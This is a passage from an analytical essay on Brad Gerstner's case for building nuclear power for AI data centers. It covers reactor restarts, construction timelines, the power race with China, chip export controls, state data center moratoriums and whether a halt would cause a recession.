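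- **Duane Arnold, Iowa**, should follow by 2029. The NRC issued its draft environmental assessment on August 3, according to the federal laboratory PNNL (2026), which is helping with the reviews.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the Associated Press that the owners weren't spending enough to make the old plants safe, especially against more extreme weather.

The hyperscalers have become nuclear customers, as the hosts hoped. Microsoft signed a 20-year contract for Three Mile Island's power and Google a 25-year one for Duane Arnold's, according to Dalrymple in New Energy World. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* reports that Google has also joined Constellation in a $4.3 billion deal to get 890 MW more out of existing reactors by upgrading equipment. Gerstner's list didn't include such upgrades, which would add most of an AP1000's output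 at about a third of Vogtle's price per megawatt.

But Gerstner had asked for a consortium that would put up money to build, and none has turned up so far. A long-term purchase contract usually pays only for electricity that is delivered, so the plant's owner carries most of the construction risk. Gurley described this problem in 2024, using the example of NuScale, which develops small modular reactors. When its plans slipped, its utility customer withdrew, and NuScale had to lay people off.

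**New AP1000s** are still mostly plans. The Texas startup Fermi has partnered with Westinghouse on four of them for an AI campus, a plan very similar to Gerstner's idea for Diablo Canyon. Fortune (2025) reported that the reactors were at least a few years away and that about 600 MW of gas turbines would come first. In South Carolina, the owner of the two unfinished V.C. Summer reactors signed a letter of intent in October 2025 on a possible sale to the investment firm Brookfield.

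Federal policy has moved toward both hosts' positions. Connecticut Public's *Michigan is trying to restart a nuclear plant* (2025) reported that President Trump signed executive orders in May 2025 meant to quadruple American nuclear power. Quadrupling it would add roughly 300 GW, or about 270 AP1000 reactors. Trump also ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to overhaul its regulations, which is close to the rewrite Gurley wants. The deadline should help developers plan, but it does not shorten the period after licensing, which lasted eleven years at Vogtle.

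Congress had not yet passed broader permitting reform on July 29, 2026, when Heatmap (2026) described it as a bipartisan deal to streamline approvals for projects from power lines to gas pipelines. If it doesn't pass by the end of the year, the next Congress will have to start again. The reform may matter more for data centers than anything the NRC does, because it would speed up approvals for power lines as well as power plants.

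### The timing problem

A company can build a data center in one or two years, and SpaceX built one in about four months. New reactors could take up to a decade, according to E&E News' *Michigan nuclear plant operator delays restart*, which describes restarts as the only near-term way to get more power from traditional nuclear plants. Gerstner estimates 12 to 15 years, so a reactor started in 2027 would open between 2039 and 2042. By his estimate, no new American reactor would open within the five to ten years for which he had modeled demand.

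The wait for an American reactor is a bigger obstacle than the price. Gerstner says SpaceX earns $22 billion a year from a gigawatt of computing. At that rate, the extra $11 billion per gigawatt that an American reactor costs equals six months of revenue, which a hyperscaler could accept. But because it can't leave a building full of chips without power for a decade, it buys gas turbines, and by the time a reactor is ready it may already have all the power it needs.

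Gerstner would probably answer that the delay is a reason to start now. He described nuclear power as "buying time", a bridge of 25 to 75 years until solar power and storage are good enough to take over. On that timescale, a reactor that opens in 2040 is still useful, and it should run for decades after today's chips are scrapped. But whoever pays for it has to bet on electricity demand in 2040, when solar panels and batteries may be much cheaper. Penn reported that Bob Keefe of the advocacy group E2 said at an August 2026 summit on nuclear waste that solar, wind and batteries are already the cheapest and fastest option.

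For the next few years, the nuclear part of Gerstner's program is limited to the three restarts and the upgrades to existing plants. If all succeed, they will add about 3.1 GW, compared with the roughly 50 GW of growth that McKinsey expects from data centers.

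## How does he connect electricity to the race with China?

Gerstner thinks the country with the most cheap electricity will be able to build the biggest AI data centers, and he doesn't want that country to be China. He is right that China is adding power much faster than the United States. But Chinese AI companies are short of advanced chips rather than electricity, so the power gap matters less today than he suggests. In 2026 he also warned that a moratorium on data centers would make the United States lose the race to China and cause a recession. His warning is partly plausible for a long national halt, but a big exaggeration for the state and local pauses that governments have ordered.

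He set out the China argument in the Diablo Canyon episode, which BG2 released on September 9, 2024. It has four steps:

1. China is adding power, especially nuclear power, much faster than the United States.
2. The world's "low cost power provider" can build bigger data centers, which hold bigger clusters of AI chips.
3. Bigger clusters may produce better AI.
4. Leadership in AI bears on national security.

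Gerstner acknowledged doubt about the weakest step in his argument. "I'm not certain that that leads to better AI," he said of the bigger clusters, but he saw enough of a chance that he said of China, "you don't wanna give them that unilateral option". So he was arguing that America should build power plants now in case cluster size turns out to matter. New reactors would be a slow way to do this, since they wouldn't open until about 2040.

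### Gurley's objections

Gurley disliked the idea of a race. Climate change is a global problem, he said, so Americans should be glad when anyone builds cheap clean power, and "everyone should be winning". He thought cheaper energy might even prevent some wars. He also called the hostility to China "a little nuts", given its lead in things like cheap electric cars. Gerstner quoted an MIT professor who thought China led in nuclear technology because it had made reactors a national priority, not because its people were smarter. Gerstner still worried about what that lead would allow China to do in AI.

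Both of them could be right. Gurley's point works for energy, because a cheap reactor in China lowers emissions for everybody. It doesn't really address the worry about AI, because if AI gives its owner a military advantage, that advantage comes at other countries' expense.

He also asked why America wouldn't buy reactors from South Korea, a friendly democracy that builds them for about the same price as China. He had asked several chatbots whether the US would ever license a Korean design, and they all said no. Gerstner replied that "we invited TSMC into Arizona to help us build chips". TSMC is the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors. Gerstner seems to have no objection to help from allies, so the two hosts disagree less here than they seem to.

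Gurley's point about location is harder to answer. He said a data center can sit in Mexico or Vietnam just as a factory can, and that it's easier to run a fiber-optic cable from Mexico than to move goods by truck. Gerstner asked whether America should then build AP1000 reactors just over the Mexican border. Gurley said people should be open-minded, and the conversation moved on without Gerstner answering his point.

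If American companies can use their neighbors' electricity, the American grid doesn't set the limit on American AI. But advanced chips need Washington's permission to leave the country, and the host government can change its rules after the data center is built. People abroad object to data centers too. Tsui reported in *Developers are rethinking data center design* (2026) that the backlash had reached Asia by September. Data centers use almost 25% of Ireland's electricity, and hardly any new ones could connect to the grid near Dublin for three years, according to *The battle for megawatts* (2026), an essay by a co-founder of Roosh Investment Group who opposes such limits.

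### Is China adding power faster?

In 2025 China added the equivalent of 40% of the entire American grid, according to *America’s AI doomers are doing Beijing’s work*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece hostile to limits on data centers. It puts China's total generating capacity at 3,960 GW at the end of March 2026, up 15.5% in a year. That is an increase of about 530 GW, more than ten times what McKinsey expects American data centers to add over several years.

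The raw figures overstate the gap because they count what plants can produce at full output, and most of China's new plants are solar and wind farms, which usually produce much less. But even if the new capacity averaged only a fifth of its full output, it would supply more than 100 GW, though China's factories, cars and air conditioners will use much of that. In April 2026 the chief executive of Constellation, which runs the largest fleet of American reactors, said the United States will not outbuild China. He is very likely right over the next few years.

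Nuclear plants are a small part of China's growth in capacity. Gerstner said at Diablo Canyon that China was adding six to eight reactors a year. Eight large reactors would add about 9 GW, less than 2% of the year's growth. But reactors run far more of the time than solar panels.

He also cited a forecast that China would pass the United States in nuclear output by about 2030, which looks slightly early. When he spoke, China had a little under 60 GW of reactors and the United States had about 97 GW. Gerstner expected China to add 25 or 30 reactors over five or six years, which would bring it to roughly 85 to 93 GW. China has been approving about ten reactors a year, so it should pass the United States in the early 2030s if construction stays on schedule.

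It doesn't matter much for AI when that happens, because a chip runs just as well on coal power. China's advantage comes from building every kind of power plant at once, along with the lines to connect them. If America wanted to copy that, it would start with permits for power lines, gas plants and solar farms, and reactors would be one of many projects.

### Power without chips

Electricity is a small part of what an AI data center costs, though Gerstner spoke of the "low cost" provider. At Diablo Canyon's price for power and Andrew Fox's estimate for chips, electricity costs about a thirteenth as much as the chips, if they last five years. Whether a company can get the power at all, and how soon, matters more than the price.

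China can supply the power. A guest on the podcast Limitless said that Chinese companies "have all the power that they need" but couldn't get Nvidia's Blackwell chips and were stuck with the H20, a weaker model that Nvidia designed to satisfy American export rules. China's building plans also suggest that it is limited by chips rather than power. The Washington Examiner piece projects that Chinese data center capacity will nearly double to 60 GW by 2030. That total is about a ninth of the generating capacity China added in a single year. If China had plenty of chips and saw AI as a race, it would probably be planning far more.

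Spare electricity can make up for weaker chips to some extent. Suppose a Chinese chip does a third as much work per watt as an American one. A Chinese data center would then need 3 GW to match an American one that draws 1 GW, and a country with spare power could supply that. This is probably the best version of Gerstner's argument. But somebody still has to make enough chips to use 3 GW, which is difficult when American rules also restrict chipmaking machines.

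Those rules are a more direct way to deny China the option Gerstner worries about, because America can refuse to sell chips but can't stop China from building power plants. The controls do slow construction. In November 2026 they had stalled billions of dollars' worth of data center deals, according to SnipVote's *Billions in Data Center Deals Grind to Halt After Chip Curbs* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg story. If Washington loosened the controls, or if Chinese chipmakers caught up, China could quickly turn its spare power into computing while American companies were still waiting for substations. That makes Gerstner's worry more reasonable for the 2030s than for now.

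### Do bigger clusters make better AI?

By June 2026 Gerstner no longer qualified the claim. "Intelligence is the log of compute," he said in the *CNBC Halftime Report with Brad Gerstner*. He was arguing that SpaceX could become a leading AI developer because it had "the largest coherent clusters in the country", meaning groups of chips wired together to work on one model.

If ability grows with the logarithm of computing, as in Gerstner's formula, each further step of improvement takes the same multiple of computing as the last. On BG2's episode of September 23, 2024, Gurley said that OpenAI's charts for its o1 model implied perhaps ten times the processing for each equal gain. At that rate, China would need about ten times as much computing as the US to get a full step ahead. Twice the computing would give it only 30% of a step (the base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.30), and 20% more would give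 about 8%. Gerstner's own formula therefore makes a moderate Chinese lead in electricity less worrying.

It matters more once companies put the models to work, because a country with twice the computing can run about twice as many copies of a model, or run each copy for longer. In the same broadcast, Gerstner said that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks current models could solve almost any problem if they ran long enough. If that's right, a country's total computing could matter more than the size of its largest cluster.

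Gerstner mostly asserted the link to national security, without saying what China would do with better AI. Many politicians in both parties also assume the link. But the Limitless guest said he would bet on America to build the most capable AI first, and that he expected China to steal it immediately. If so, bigger American clusters would help China too, and securing the labs would matter at least as much as building power plants.

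### The moratorium warning

In 2026, Gerstner warned that halting data center construction would bring a recession and "high unemployment", and would "cede the entire global game to China". The AI-written profile in CEOInterviews' *Brad Gerstner on AI competition* quotes him without naming the interview. The quotes may have come from a late May CNBC appearance, which the profile also describes, or from a conversation on the technology show TBPN, whose notes list his view that America must keep investing in data centers "to stay ahead of China". No recording found so far confirms the source.

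He almost certainly gave the warning before New York announced its moratorium in mid-July, because the profile refers to an app launch on July 4, 2026 as still to come. The obvious target at the time was a national bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Sanders's Senate office called the proposed halt a "reasonable pause" to ensure the safety of humanity in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, dated March 25. The halt would last until Congress passed laws to limit the harm to the climate, utility bills and jobs, and to share AI companies' wealth with the public.

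Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had a similar reaction to Gerstner's, saying a moratorium "simply means China is going to move quicker", according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026).

A national halt with no end date probably would help China. TBPN Digest's *Sanders and AOC introduce bill to halt all new data center construction* (2026) describes the conditions for lifting it as unachievable without global coordination. But "the entire global game" is too strong. The same analysis predicts that much of the investment would move to allies such as Canada and Australia, which is similar to Gurley's point about Mexico. The bill would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections, including China, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, from Sanders's Senate office.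 Since chips are what China lacks, that ban would offset some of the help.

### Why New York and Texas paused

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause of up to a year on new data centers of 50 MW or more, the first statewide moratorium of its kind, according to Webull's *Trump Slams New York Data Center Moratorium as 'Terrible Decision'*. The order delays certain environmental permits while the state studies data centers' effects on the grid and the environment. The next day, Bennett (2026), in *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings*, quoted Energy Secretary Chris Wright calling the pause "backwards" and Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, warning that "China wins".

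A one-year pause in New York seems unlikely to do that. *The battle for megawatts* puts the data center projects in the state's grid queue at nearly 12 GW in May 2026. That is about 1% of the terawatt of grid connections that AI labs have requested, much of which will never be built. Developers who can't wait a year can go to another state.

That gets harder if the other states do the same. In August the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, paused approvals until companies told the state more about their use of power and water. President Trump called the pause a mistake, but his reason was that "there are other communities that want it" (Texas Tribune, 2026). He was describing projects that would move elsewhere in America, with the money going to the towns that accepted them.

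Fewer towns are approving data centers. Arnab Pal, a guest on the energy podcast Volts, counted 120 moratoriums across 38 states. *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide* (Zafar, 2026) reported that 14 states had floated bans and that Maine's had failed by one vote. The $130 billion of stalled projects came from a single quarter. In Virginia, the developer QTS canceled a huge project, Digital Gateway. *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure* (Hsiao, 2026) contrasted these local fights with China's central planning. Local opposition may now slow American data centers as much as the shortage of power plants does, and building a new reactor wouldn't resolve that opposition.

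The opponents have practical reasons. When a utility builds lines and substations for a data center, it usually recovers the cost from its customers, and households can end up paying part of it. If the data center never opens, they may pay for equipment that nobody uses. Tyson Slocum of the advocacy group Public Citizen raised the issue in Congress in April 2025. Slocum (2025) asked for firmer protection for ratepayers and grid reliability, and warned that burning more gas at home while exporting more would raise prices. He called new nuclear capacity "largely theoretical and absurdly expensive".

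Residents also complain about a lack of consent. According to PBS, they object to secretive deals and tax breaks as well as to the use of water and energy. PBS cited a poll in which seven in ten Americans would oppose a data center in their community and a majority would support a national moratorium. Opposition that broad is hard to dismiss as a few activists, which is how Gerstner tended to describe the people who fought Diablo Canyon.

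But moratoriums are a crude answer to these problems. *Data center distortions*, a Faster, Please! podcast interview with the energy analyst Shuting Pomerleau, raised the possibility that data centers are exposing faults the grid has had for years, in which case a pause wouldn't fix them. Ireland has a better compromise. It now lets data centers connect if they provide generation or storage on site or nearby, which protects other customers while still letting companies build.

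The politics don't follow party lines, since a Republican governor ordered a pause while Democratic senators attacked the idea. Investors still treated the Democrats' victory in the November midterms as a threat. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5, and Reuters (2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors worried data center construction might slow and also had doubts about financing and returns.

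### Would a halt cause a recession?

Some people on Wall Street have made claims similar to Gerstner's. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Deutsche Bank thought AI spending was keeping the United States out of recession. Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, warned in October 2026 that a halt to AI data centers could threaten growth, according to Compute Forecast's *BlackRock’s Larry Fink Warns AI Data Center Halt Risks Recession* (2026).

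The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, came to a much smaller number. He estimated in November that building data centers had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small despite the enormous spending because GDP measures what a country produces, and most of the money goes to imports. When a company buys $35 billion of chips from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $35 billion and cancel out in GDP. If the company stops buying, much of the lost production is in Taiwan.

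Furman put the gain at about 0.6% once he included the stock market boom that came with the construction, since richer shareholders spend more. The American economy normally grows by around 2% a year, so losing that 0.6% within twelve months would cut growth to about 1.4%, which is a bad year but not a recession. It wouldn't all vanish, because builders could still finish projects already under way if new ones were banned.

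For Gerstner to be right, a moratorium would have to set off a much larger shock, most likely a crash in AI stocks that reduced lending and consumer spending. That could happen, because AI companies have borrowed heavily and their share prices depend on years of further growth. But the danger would then come from how much investors had bet on AI, and disappointing revenue could cause the same crash without a moratorium.

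"High unemployment" is the least plausible part. According to the Washington Examiner piece, which is written to make the boom sound big, five new sites of OpenAI's Stargate project account for more than 25,000 on-site jobs. It takes about 1.7 million lost jobs, nearly 70 times as many, to raise the US unemployment rate by one percentage point. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, pays electricians about $35 an hour, nearly double what local homebuilders can pay. If work there halted, those electricians would lose a good wage, but builders would want to hire them. In remarks collected in CEOInterviews' *Brad Gerstner*, Gerstner said the biggest debate in the market includes whether the country has enough manpower to build its data centers.
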